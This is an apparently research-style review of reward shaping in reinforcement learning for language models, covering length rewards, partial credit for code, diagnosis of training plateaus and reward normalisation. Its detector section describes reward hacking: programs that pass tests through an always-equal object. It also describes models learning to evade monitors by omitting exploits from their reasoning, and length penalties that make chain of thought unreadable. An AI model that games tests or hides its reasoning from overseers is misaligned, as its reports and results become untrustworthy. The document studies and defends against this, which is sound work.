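Pradipta's length reward was meant to discourage short wrong answers. Before a weight of 0.1 was applied, the reward rose from −0.9 at zero length to −0.1 at 500 tokens for a wrong answer, and from 0.8 to 1.8 for a correct one. Longer responses therefore earned more whether or not they were right. Three of the five runs with this reward collapsed, and Pradipta found that the model had learned to write long responses with little content.

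Rewards for shorter responses can fail in the same way. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 updates, sampling 16 attempts per question. One of their rewards penalized length in both right and wrong answers, subtracting 0.3 times the fraction of an 8,192-token limit that the reasoning used. Average length fell from 5,553 tokens to 561, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.8% to 68.0%.

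Suppose a group consists of two wrong answers, one with 2,000 tokens of reasoning and the other with 200. Their rewards are −0.073 and −0.007, which GRPO turns into advantages of −1 and 1, so the update favours stopping early. The advantages would be the same if the lengths differed by one token. If only correct answers can earn a length bonus, both wrong answers receive 0 and the group has no effect on the update.

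Lee and colleagues conclude that length penalties on wrong answers are a primary cause of collapse. To test this, they gave every correct answer a brevity bonus of up to 0.3 and varied the weight on the length of wrong answers. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and average token count.

| Weight on wrong answers | After 600 updates | After 1,200 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0, first seed | 88.0%, 3,937 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
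| 0, second seed | 80.6%, 1,634 | 59.6%, 591 |
| 0.01 | 76.0%, 1,598 | 65.8%, 901 |
| 0.05 | 83.8%, 1,823 | 61.8%, 991 |
| 0.10 | 87.6%, 2,912 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

All three runs with a weight above zero collapsed, but so did one of the two runs with a weight of zero. If every run had a 50% chance of collapsing regardless of the weight, all three runs with a weight above zero would still collapse one time in eight.

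The explanation assumes that longer wrong answers lose more, but under the reward printed in the paper, −β(1 − ℓ/L), the shortest wrong answers lose the most. Here β is the weight, ℓ the length and L the limit. If the runs used this formula, the term should have slowed the shortening, and the runs with larger weights did collapse later.

A simpler possible cause is the brevity bonus, which all five runs share. When all 16 answers in a group are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and normalisation turns even small differences in length into ordinary-sized updates, which can do plenty of damage over hundreds of steps. Lee and colleagues call this second route to collapse over-compression. In their mathematical account, however, they overstate the effect by claiming that advantages can grow without limit as lengths converge. In a group of two, the advantages are always 1 and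 −1, and in a group of 16 none can exceed about 3.9.

Giving the length bonus only to correct answers therefore removes one clear incentive to give up, but does not make a length reward safe. Lee and colleagues' method, ACOER, adds two controls. It measures length against a recent average instead of a fixed limit, and it cuts the weight of the bonus by 5% whenever accuracy has dropped by 2 points or more. This gave 88.4% accuracy with 2,134 tokens. GRPO with no length term kept accuracy at 88.8% and still cut the average to 4,091 tokens. ACOER's shorter answers came with lower accuracy on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale, where it fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

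### Partial credit for code

Partial credit is attractive because a program that fails one test out of ten is usually closer to a solution than one that doesn't run. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything, then adds up to 0.4 in proportion to the tests passed. Crashes and empty outputs, which made up many of its failures, therefore get different rewards. But a program that prints one irrelevant word gets 0.6, and passing half the tests adds only 0.2.

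*COBALT* (2026) trains models to revise programs over several turns. In preliminary runs, models trained with a reward equal to the share of tests passed kept producing partly correct programs. The paper instead uses a staged reward, with a small bonus for improving on the best earlier attempt.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) made a more careful comparison, using a 32-billion-parameter model and competitive programming problems. Slow programs pass tests with small inputs but run out of time on large ones. The team first trained separate models, each rewarded on a different set of tests, with the sets nested. The most lenient reward used only tests with inputs shorter than 100 characters, and the strictest used every test.

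With stricter rewards, fewer programs ran out of time or memory, but more gave wrong answers. On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the share of problems solved stayed about the same because the two changes nearly cancelled out. On one problem about falling bars, the leniently trained model gave up on a clever method, wrote a slow simulation and solved the problem in all five attempts, while the strictly trained model kept revising the clever method and failed every time.

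They then combined the six rewards into one, paying a sixth for each set of tests passed:

$$R_{\text{shape}} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k} R_k$$

where R_k is 1 if the program passes every test in set k and 0 otherwise. The reward curve became smoother, but the final solve rate didn't improve, and the model landed on the same trade-off between slow and wrong programs. A second version, which rose continuously with the size of the smallest input that broke the program, did slightly worse. That version pays about 0.99 to a program that first fails at 900,000 characters, so it offers almost nothing for fixing the last failure.

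Zheng and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the result. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for a reward R is known to be proportional to π₀ exp(R/β), where π₀ is the starting policy. Substituting the average reward gives

$$\pi_{\text{shape}} \propto \Big(\prod_k \pi_k\Big)^{1/6}$$

where π_k is the best policy for R_k alone. The shaped policy is a geometric mean of the six others. They conclude that a fixed formula for partial credit only recombines information that the test results already contain.

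The algebra is correct, but it predicts large differences in solve rate where the experiments found almost none. Suppose 5% of the starting model's programs pass everything, 45% pass only the three easiest sets and the rest pass none. With β = 0.2, the best policy for the strictest reward solves the problem 89% of the time. This falls to 55% for the shaped reward, because partly correct programs gain probability too, and to 10% for the most lenient reward.

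Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the actual training also had no KL penalty. Without one, both the shaped reward and the strictest reward are highest for a policy that passes every test. They offer the formula as intuition, not as a description of GRPO.

Whether the average adds information also depends on what it is compared with. It adds none to the six separate rewards, but it ranks failed programs that the strictest reward alone would all score 0. A formula for the final optimum also doesn't account for whether training ever samples a success. Partial credit might therefore still help a weaker model, as it sometimes did in the two-constraint experiments by Shang and colleagues.

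The evidence on the main point is moderately strong. Zheng and colleagues ran each shaped version only once, but they compared it with a family of runs whose trade-off held across seeds. They also used a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so a sixth of a point stays small even when every attempt fails. Standard GRPO would amplify it and could give a different result.

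They suspect that partial credit didn't help because it doesn't show why a program failed. To test more detailed feedback, they gave the model its failed programs along with counts of wrong answers, crashes and timeouts, and trained it to repair them. A control used the same number of extra attempts to write new programs from scratch. Repair training solved 62.6% of all LiveCodeBench problems on the first attempt, compared with 61.2% for the control and 61.5% for ordinary training. On the hard problems it solved 30.9%, about the same as the control's 30.8%. The model got better at repairing failed programs, succeeding 17.9% of the time on hard problems compared with 14.2%, but this did little to help it write correct programs on the first attempt.

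## How can a plateau caused by the shaping reward be recognised?

Accuracy can stop improving for reasons unrelated to the shaping reward. The task may be too hard for the model, the answer checker may reject correct answers, or the test may have too few questions to reveal a real gain. With good records of the training run, a designer can rule out several of these explanations with little effort. To find out whether the shaping reward is responsible, the designer can continue training from a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) both with and without the reward.

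### Which measures rise and which don't

When a shaping reward has stopped helping, the total reward and the rewarded behaviour keep rising, but the outcome reward doesn't, and accuracy on held-out questions is flat or falling. Take a search agent that earns 1 for a correct answer and another 0.3 for finding the necessary passage:

| Update | Found the passage | Correct in training | Average total reward | Held-out accuracy |
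|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 30% | 0.450 | 29% |
| 600 | 90% | 30% | 0.570 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 26% | 0.545 | 25% |

Between updates 200 and 600, the total reward rises by 0.12, and the shaping bonus accounts for all of the increase. At update 1,000, the total reward is still well above its first value, although the agent now answers fewer questions correctly.

A plateau can also have other causes. If the share of correct answers rises in training but not on held-out questions, the model is probably overfitting. If neither the share of correct answers nor the rewarded behaviour is rising, either nearly every rollout already earns the bonus or something is preventing the model from learning at all.

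*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a divergence between the judge used for training and a separate reference judge. It trains a 4-billion-parameter model on the verdicts of a judging model of the same size. Between updates 320 and 460, the training judge's rating of the trained model rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the reference judge's rating fell from 803 to 502. Only the directions are comparable, because the paper fitted each judge's ratings on a separate scale. The paper does not claim to have found the mechanism or a decline that people would notice.

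If the shaping reward keeps rising while accuracy stays flat, the shaping reward isn't helping at the moment, but that doesn't necessarily mean it is holding accuracy back. If the model can't do the next step of the task, accuracy will stay flat even if the designer removes the shaping reward.

### What to log

The average total reward, the most obvious curve to watch, doesn't show which reward terms are rising or whether accuracy is improving. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a model for more than 160 updates. Average rewards ranged from 0.01 to about 0.5 at first, and later stayed between 0.45 and 0.55 for long stretches. Separate plots show the length and punctuation terms rising and the explanations getting longer. These changes account for at least part of the gain in reward, but they don't show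 whether the explanations became more accurate.

A useful log for a run with shaping rewards contains:

- each reward term by itself, and accuracy on a fixed set of held-out questions
- how often the rewarded behaviour occurs in correct rollouts and in wrong ones
- the share of groups in which all rollouts have the same outcome reward, and the share in which they all have the same total reward
- entropy, response length, the number of tool calls, and the share of rollouts that end without an answer

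Measuring the rewarded behaviour separately in correct and wrong rollouts shows which of them receive the bonuses. Suppose accuracy stays at 30% while use of the required format rises from 80% to 98% among correct rollouts and from 40% to 95% among wrong ones. Wrong rollouts then account for about 88% of the increase in bonuses.

The two group measures show how often the shaping terms determine the update. If 55% of groups have identical outcome rewards but only 10% have identical totals, the shaping terms alone set the direction of the update in 45% of groups. Under standard GRPO, those updates are full-sized however small the bonus. A high share of such groups is normal early in training on a hard task, but it is more worrying if it persists for hundreds of updates while accuracy stays flat.

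Saved rollouts let the designer investigate questions that nobody thought of beforehand. Verma kept one line per attempt, with the question, reward terms, queries, retrieved documents and type of failure. The training software passed only the model's text and the reference answer to the reward function, so Verma had to recover the rest from the transcript. In most failures on one set of everyday questions, the agent found the right evidence but copied out an imprecise answer, while in most failures on questions about obscure people and places, it didn't find the evidence. A bonus for retrieval could therefore help much more with the obscure questions.

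Training reward values cannot be compared across reward designs, as Jayadas and colleagues showed with three rewards for the same search agent. Changing the weight on a reward term during a run causes the same problem, because the reward curve jumps even if the model stays the same.

Scoring every run with one measure that has no effect on training makes runs with different reward designs comparable. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trains a model that answers legal questions on surface features of the text, and also logs the true reward for each rollout with a weight of zero. A designer comparing four reward designs can log exact match in the same way for all four and compare those curves instead of the total rewards.

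### Splitting accuracy at the rewarded step

If a task can't be solved without the rewarded step, as in *ATTRICITE*, the second term of the earlier accuracy formula disappears, leaving

$$\text{accuracy} = P(\text{step succeeds}) \times P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{step succeeds})$$

Suppose a search agent finds the necessary passage for 250 of 500 test questions and answers 150 of those correctly, so its accuracy is 50% × 60% = 30%. After more training with a retrieval bonus, it finds the passage for 375 questions, including the original 250, but still answers only 150 correctly. Its accuracy is still 30% (75% × 40%), because it finds the passage more often but is less likely to answer correctly when it does.

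There are two very different ways to get that result:

| Questions | Correct before | Correct after, if the new questions are harder | Correct after, if the agent uses passages less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 with the passage found both times | 150 | 145 | 100 |
| 125 with the passage found only after training | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 150 |

In the first case, the agent uses passages about as well as before but has also found passages for questions it can't answer anyway, so the bonus has had little effect, good or bad. In the second, the agent has become worse at something it could already do, so the bonus (or something else in training) may have damaged the second step. The overall figures are identical in both cases, so the comparison has to use the questions for which the agent found a passage both times.

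### The oracle test

In an oracle test, the designer supplies a perfect result for the rewarded step and lets the model do the rest. For a search agent, the designer pastes the right passage into the text; for a bug-fixing agent, they could name the faulty function. If the reward is for formatting, a more lenient program can extract the answers from badly formatted responses. The increase in accuracy estimates how much the model could gain from perfecting that step alone.

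The agent correctly answered 60% of the 250 questions whose passages it found, but it may do worse on the other 250 even when given their passages. Suppose the designer supplies all 500 passages, and the agent answers the original 250 questions as before but gets only 40 of the others right. Its accuracy is then 190 out of 500, or 38%, so even a retrieval bonus that worked perfectly could add only 8 points until the agent learns to make better use of what it finds. If accuracy with all the passages supplied were 58% instead, retrieval would be the main bottleneck, and the designer should ask why the bonus isn't improving it enough.

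Running the test on both an early and a late checkpoint shows whether the model's ability to use passages has changed during training. If accuracy with the supplied passage falls from 38% to 31%, the model has become worse at using passages, and retrieval can't have caused the drop.

The test result can be too optimistic, because a single clean passage at the start of the text is easier to use than the same passage among several irrelevant ones after three searches. It can also be too pessimistic, because a model trained to search may handle an unexpected passage poorly. Putting the passage where a search result normally appears, along with the usual number of irrelevant passages, reduces both problems.

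Jin and colleagues' comparison of search engines is a weaker version of the test. From the keyword engine to the strongest engine, exact match rose by about 0.6 points for each one-point improvement in retrieval. Better retrieval could therefore still improve their agents, even though the retrieval bonus didn't.

### Other explanations for flat accuracy

**The task is out of reach.** Sampling the starting model many times on each training task shows whether the outcome reward has any successes to reinforce. If the model solves 30 of 50 tasks at least once in 100 attempts each, it has plenty of successes to learn from. If it solves only 3, the shaping reward may keep updating the model without leading it to solutions. A task with no successes in 100 attempts may still be solvable, since a success rate of up to about 3% is consistent with that result.

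**Rewards do not vary within most groups.** If total rewards are identical within 90% of groups, the reward-driven update comes from the remaining 10% and learning will be slow. The tasks are too hard if those identical groups all fail, and have become too easy for the model if they all succeed.

**Entropy has collapsed.** In the first version of Verma's search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 updates. The rollouts in each group became more alike and learning stalled, although the program kept running normally. When entropy collapses, the rewarded behaviour usually stops improving too, because near-identical rollouts earn near-identical bonuses. A shaping reward can cause the collapse, so it helps to check whether the rewarded behaviour took over before entropy fell.

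*Autorubric* (2026), which rewards a model for meeting a list of criteria, shows how a general decline differs from over-optimisation. The average score on held-out prompts peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45, while format compliance remained stable and the KL divergence stayed within bounds. The training score also fell, from 0.825 in the third pass through the data to 0.698 in the fifth, and so did entropy. If the model had been exploiting its reward, the training score should have stayed high. The paper notes that these measurements can't rule out a badly specified reward.

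Low entropy alone is not a reason to stop a run. Verma stopped one run because its entropy had dropped below a set limit, but after being resumed, the run achieved the best held-out score of the methods compared.

**The answer checker is wrong.** In an example from Verma's logs, an agent searches for the capital of Burkina Faso, answers "Ouagadougou is the capital..." and gets an exact-match score of 0. Reading a random sample of rejected answers is the simplest way to find such errors. If accuracy is 40% and 12 of 100 rejected answers turn out to be correct, the checker understates accuracy by about 7 points. Accepted answers need the same check. If the checker accepts wrong answers, the model may learn to produce them, and then even the outcome reward would rise without any real improvement.

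Verma tested what was supposed to be the same model twice, with 500 questions per dataset each time, and got averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Possible causes include differences in the questions, tool descriptions, answer extraction or search indexes. This 7.7-point gap is larger than most effects of shaping rewards on search agents, so both versions of a model need to go through exactly the same evaluation.

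**The benchmark is saturated.** A model that already solves nearly every question has little room to improve. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger one on GSM8K, where their scores were already close, and gained about 1 point, too little to distinguish from chance. If much stronger models score about the same, a harder benchmark is needed. The highest achievable score may also be well below 100% if some reference answers are wrong.

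### A software-repair agent that didn't learn

A series of runs by Verma shows how hard these explanations can be to separate. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter agent to fix real bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of GitHub issues with tests that check the repair. The agent issued commands in a sealed environment and trained on about 280 tasks. In the first run, it earned a reward of 1 if the tests passed and 0 otherwise.

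The first run collapsed within about 30 updates. Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and the outputs shrank to around four tokens. The second and third runs added a KL penalty and a method for controlling entropy. Neither collapsed, but reward declined in the third. In the fourth, Verma added shaping rewards for the length of the output, the commands the agent ran, the output they produced and the changes it made to the code. There were no longer any groups in which every attempt scored zero, and the reward signal was stable for the first time. The fifth run collapsed after about 20 updates. The sixth used a different learning-rate schedule and stronger stabilisers, and ran until Verma stopped it at update 146.

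By then the sixth run was stable, but it wasn't getting better at fixing bugs. Only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. The highest rewards still came from the same tasks.

Verma concludes that the shaping rewards fixed the lack of spread but encouraged activity instead of repair, so the agent made more edits and ran more tests without solving anything. This is plausible, because a wrong repair could earn all of those bonuses. But the average reward fell slightly, from about 0.196 at update 16 to 0.181 at the end. If the agent had been earning more and more bonuses, the average should have risen, unless another term fell or the bonuses had already levelled off. Plotting the four reward terms separately would show which of these happened.

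The figures fit better with a task that was too difficult. If 5% of rollouts pass a test and the passes are spread evenly, 66% of groups of eight rollouts contain none. If all the passes come from a tenth of the tasks, at least 90% of groups contain none. Shaping can make the rewards in those groups differ, but it can't supply an example of a successful repair. Verma also lists sparse test passes as the most serious cause of the failure, ahead of misdirected shaping and the model's limits.

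None of this rules out the shaping rewards as a cause of the plateau, since no two runs differ only in whether they used these rewards. The fourth run also changed how the training loss was averaged over tokens. An oracle test, in which the agent is told which function is faulty, would have been useful. If the agent still couldn't repair the code, changing the shaping rewards would have been unlikely to help.

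### How large a change is more than noise?

A test of n questions on which a model has accuracy p has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 500 questions and an accuracy of 40%, the standard error is 2.2 points and the 95% confidence interval is about ±4.3 points. A change from 40% to 43% is within that range. If two models answered separate sets of 500 questions, the interval for the difference between them would be wider, about ±6.1 points.

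Testing both models on the same questions narrows it, because questions that both get right or both get wrong drop out of the comparison. Let b be the number of questions that only the new model answers correctly and c the number that only the old one does. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

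Suppose the old model answers 200 of 500 questions correctly and the new one 215. If the new model corrects 35 of the old model's errors but misses 20 questions the old one got right, the difference is 3.0 points with an interval of ±2.9, which barely excludes zero. If those counts are 75 and 60, the difference is the same but the interval is ±4.5. Pairing therefore helps most when the models agree on most questions, as neighbouring checkpoints from one run often do.

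Small tests are especially misleading for choosing a checkpoint. Verma measured 66.7% on one test set and 41.7% on another, with about 36 questions each. On 500 questions, the same model scored 55.6% and 35.0%.

Picking the highest score also introduces a bias. If ten equally good checkpoints had independent scores with a standard error of 2.2 points, the highest-scoring one would on average score 3.4 points too high. Later checkpoints would then seem to have declined. Using the same questions for every checkpoint reduces this bias by making the scores less independent, but doesn't remove it. *Autorubric* picked its best of ten checkpoints on 81 prompts and warns that the scores on those prompts don't independently confirm the improvement. Testing the chosen checkpoint on a second set of questions, used only once, gives a fairer estimate.

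These intervals account only for the choice of test questions, not for differences between training runs, which can be just as large. A claim about a reward design therefore needs several seeds as well as enough questions.

### Branching from one checkpoint

The strongest test of whether a shaping reward is causing a plateau is to remove it and change nothing else. The designer takes a checkpoint, including the optimiser's internal state, from around the start of the plateau and trains two copies of it on the same questions for the same number of updates. One copy keeps the shaping term and the other doesn't. If accuracy rises only in the copy without the term, the term was holding accuracy back. If accuracy falls in that copy, the model still depended on the term.

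Comparing two copies branched from the same run is more informative than comparing two runs from the beginning, because the copies share the same history up to the branch. It also takes less compute. The final training run of an 8-billion-parameter research agent in *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) used 27,000 GPU-hours, so repeating the whole run for every reward term would take a lot of compute.

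One agent searches the web and scientific papers and writes long answers with citations. A judging model scores each answer against criteria specific to the question, and the agent also receives shaping rewards for format, searching and citations. Suppose a designer split a training run of this agent into two copies, and the copy with the citation reward ended with an average score of 60.5, while the copy without it ended with 61. The half-point gap would be too small to show that the reward did harm, but there would be no sign that it raised the average. The citations might still have improved, since an average over several measures can hide a gain in one of them.

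If accuracy stays flat in both copies, the shaping reward may still have caused the plateau. The model may have learned the rewarded behaviour so strongly that it no longer tries alternatives, as happened to Wang's household agents when the prediction bonus faded too slowly. One way to test this is to branch again from a checkpoint saved before that behaviour became dominant.

Removing a bonus from the reward also changes how many groups produce an update. If accuracy improves, the bonus may have rewarded the wrong behaviour or only added noise. A third copy of the run, with a random bonus of the same variance, distinguishes these explanations. Wang used this method to find that noise caused part of the loss in accuracy.

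### Automatic detectors

Reading thousands of rollouts by hand is impractical, so several teams have built detectors for reward hacking. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built one that reads a model's internal activations. They worked with a 20-billion-parameter coding model in an environment whose flaws let programs pass the tests without solving the problem, for example by returning an object that counted as equal to any expected answer.

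Because the base model almost never exploited these flaws, a second model wrote example solutions in which an exploit was used, considered but rejected, or never considered. Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran these texts through the base model, recorded its activations and trained a small network on them to recognise the hacking passages. They then applied this network, without retraining, to a version of the model that had learned to hack during 360 steps of reinforcement learning.

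Among 553 responses from the later model, the detector caught every hacked one and raised 14 false alarms. Ten of the 14 contained reasoning about an exploit. One, for instance, ended after the model had chosen an exploit but before it wrote any code. For individual tokens, the detector's area under the ROC curve was 0.995, so a randomly chosen hacking token would score higher than a randomly chosen non-hacking one 99.5% of the time.

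These results don't show how well the detector would find an unexpected exploit, because the labels for whole responses came from fixed rules for known exploits. False alarms also matter more when hacking is rare. Suppose a detector catches every hack but wrongly flags 4% of honest rollouts. If 10 of 1,000 rollouts are hacked, it flags those 10 and about 40 honest ones, so about four out of five alarms are false.

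Another approach is to look for exploits before training. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* uses a language model to rewrite another model's instructions until its reward rises, without changing its weights. If the reward has a loophole, the new instructions often describe it in plain language. On three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, a monitor detected frequent hacking more consistently from these instructions than from the written reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning. When hacking was rare, the monitor was less successful with both sources. The AI judges used for these measurements agreed with human labels 88% of the time, while the two human labellers agreed with each other 93% of the time.

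The comparison is biased towards the instructions, because the paper uses exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning, and in most of the experiments the optimiser was told to look for exploits. Still, reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model, so a designer could try optimising instructions against a new shaping reward with fairly little compute.

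*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector against a model trained to evade it, then multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks when the detector flags a likely exploit. In a coding task with Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the rate of gamed solutions from 56.9% to 18.4%, and the share of held-out problems solved rose from 37.1% to 38.4%. The detector uses the activations of a learned reward model, so it would not work directly with a reward based on a simple rule, such as a format check.

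A reward-hacking detector can miss a plateau, because a plateau can occur without hacking. The absence of alarms is therefore weak evidence that a shaping reward is working.

### Training against the detector

Penalising the behaviour a detector finds can teach the model to avoid detection instead of stopping the behaviour. For instance, if the detector reads the model's written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by taking the same shortcuts without mentioning them.

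A shaping reward can make reasoning harder to monitor even if nobody uses the monitor in training. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* distinguishes rewards that conflict with clear reasoning from those that support it or don't affect it. When a model had to track a series of coin flips, a length penalty that conflicted with clear reasoning led it to use abbreviations that readers could no longer interpret with certainty. A designer who rewards short responses may therefore lose some of the evidence needed to explain a later plateau.

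Training on a detector doesn't always backfire. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used their detector to guide training in the same coding environment. Hacking stayed near zero even when they trained for twice as long, and the model solved more held-out problems without hacking than it did after ordinary training. Beigi and colleagues also achieved their gains by using a detector in the reward. Both detectors read internal activations, which may be harder for a model to disguise than written reasoning, but results from a few environments with known exploits are not enough to establish that. A designer who trains on a detector needs a second check that doesn't affect the reward, such as human review of a random sample of rollouts.

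### Diagnostic table

| Observation | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward and rewarded behaviour rise, outcome reward and held-out accuracy don't | The shaping reward isn't helping and may be doing harm | Branch with and without it |
| The rewarded step succeeds more often, but a perfect result for that step adds little accuracy | The bottleneck is elsewhere | Run an oracle test on the next step |
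| Accuracy rises in training but not on held-out questions | Overfitting | Train on more varied questions |
| The starting model almost never solves a training task, even in 100 attempts | The task is out of reach | Try easier tasks |
| Most groups have identical total rewards | No reward spread | See whether the groups all fail or all succeed |
| Entropy falls, rollouts look alike and the rewarded behaviour stalls too | Entropy collapse | See which change came first |
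| Correct answers turn up among the rejected ones | Faulty answer checker | Rescore the saved rollouts |
| Much stronger models get about the same score | Saturated benchmark | Use a harder test |
| The paired interval for the change includes zero | Possibly noise | Add questions and training seeds |

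## Does changing the weights or the form of the reward help?

Lowering the weight of a shaping reward that interferes with the task often helps surprisingly little under GRPO. Giving the shaping reward only for correct answers has worked better, but it requires a model that already gets some answers right.

### Lowering the weight

In the clearest test, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (*GDPO*, 2026) trained reasoning models on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Staying under the limit is much easier than solving the problem. A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 updates, while its correctness dropped. Under GRPO, correctness then recovered but started to fall again after about 400 of the 500 updates.

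The team repeated the training on a 7-billion-parameter model with four different weights on the length reward. They also tried a gated version, in which only correct answers could earn the length reward, and GDPO, their own alternative to GRPO. Each cell below gives accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, followed by the share of responses over the length limit. The untrained model scored 55.4%, and 85.6% of its responses were over the limit.

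| Weight on length | GRPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

Under plain GRPO, halving the weight barely changed how often the model went over the limit, and only the cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. Accuracy rose slightly as the weight fell, but even the best of these runs ended below the untrained model. The differences between neighbouring cells mean little because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so solving one more of them every time adds 3.3 points.

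Liu and colleagues attribute the weak effect to difficulty, arguing that a model optimizes the easier reward largely regardless of its weight. GRPO's arithmetic must also explain part of the effect, because the weight cancels out when every answer in a group is wrong, as it did for the format bonus in groups of four.

### Normalising each reward separately

The paper's own example of what GRPO loses has two rollouts and two rewards of 0 or 1. In one group, the first rollout earns nothing and the second earns one reward, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another, the second rollout earns both rewards, so the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, −0.71 and 0.71. (The paper divides by G − 1 when it computes the standard deviation, which is why these aren't −1 and 1.)

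GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalises each reward within the group before adding them up:

$$A_i = w_1\,\frac{r_{1,i} - \text{mean}(r_1)}{\text{std}(r_1)} + w_2\,\frac{r_{2,i} - \text{mean}(r_2)}{\text{std}(r_2)}$$

The first group still gets −0.71 and 0.71, but the second now gets −1.41 and 1.41. A final step rescales the advantages over the whole batch so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

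The example is extreme, because with only two rollouts GRPO gives the same two advantages however small the difference in reward. But the change also makes the weights matter in groups where GRPO cancels them. If every answer in a group is wrong and half are too long, GRPO produces the same advantages whether the length weight is 1 or 0.25. GDPO applies the weight after normalising, so the advantages at 0.25 are a quarter as large as at 1, before the rescaling.

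A side effect of GDPO is that a nearly saturated reward can still outweigh correctness. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct, and the only answer over the limit is one of the correct ones. With both weights at 1, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −0.88, the same as a wrong answer within the limit. GDPO gives it −2.87, because its length reward is far from the group's average when the other 15 answers are within the limit. This probably explains why GDPO enforced the limit more strictly than GRPO.

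GDPO usually did somewhat better than GRPO. On a tool-calling task, averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. Its rate of correct format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the change that had worked for Wang's household agents. Without the division, accuracy was 29.3% and the rate of correct format was 0%. The correctness reward in this task ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the format differences may have been too small to matter without the division.

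In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) independently arrived at nearly the same normalisation. They trained models to identify aircraft, flowers and cars in photographs, with one reward for format and another for the correct label. Normalising the two rewards separately raised accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. The seeds were fixed, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but its consistency is encouraging.

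The results on code are less favourable. With two rewards, one for the share of tests passed and a gated one for length, GDPO beat GRPO by 1.1 to 3.3 points on four sets of programming problems. Liu and colleagues then added a third reward for programs that run without errors. Under GDPO, errors fell on all four sets, from 13.2% to 2.5% on one of them, but so did the share of tests passed, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. Under GRPO, that share rose on three of the four sets, so GDPO's lead in tests passed almost disappeared.

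In this small example, an intermediate measure improves but the main one does not. The formula may explain why. GDPO brings every reward to the same scale before weighting it, so adding a third reward at equal weights reduces the main reward's share of the total from a half to a third, even if the designer meant the new one to be minor.

Verma reports a more complete failure with the five-part reward for the search agent. Verma's method also carries the name GDPO, though it stands for Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, and Verma distinguishes it from NVIDIA's. It too normalises each part within the group and then combines them. None of the four versions beat the ordinary gated sum:

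| Version | Change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Five separately normalised parts | Failed; best score not measured |
| G2 | Parts based on search strategy | Crashed or unstable; best score not measured |
| G3 | The same, with gating | Ran out of memory at about step 213, with no learning |
| G4 | Parts weighted by their marginal usefulness | No learning by about step 250 |

Verma calls this a clean negative result, which is too strong when one run ran out of memory and two have no score. Also doubtful is Verma's explanation that the parts are correlated, so normalising them separately makes their updates cancel. If two rewards rise and fall together, their normalised versions mostly agree, and the updates add up. Verma's notes on G4 suggest a simpler explanation, that the correctness signal was diluted. With five equally weighted parts, correctness would supply only a fifth of the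 total. I expect NVIDIA's method would have the same weakness if a designer gave many minor terms equal weights.

### Paying only for correct answers

A gate removes the reward for being brief and wrong. For the length limit, the total becomes

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + w\,R_{\text{length}}\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the answer is correct}]$$

where the last factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In the group of 16 above, the long correct answer's advantage changes from −0.88 to 0.06 under GRPO, and from −2.87 to 0.12 under GDPO. The wrong answers get −0.97 and −1.88. The update therefore stops treating a long correct answer like a wrong one.

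At a weight of 1, gating raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO. Only GDPO with gating exceeded the untrained model's 55.4%. Gating also made the early drop in correctness much smaller.

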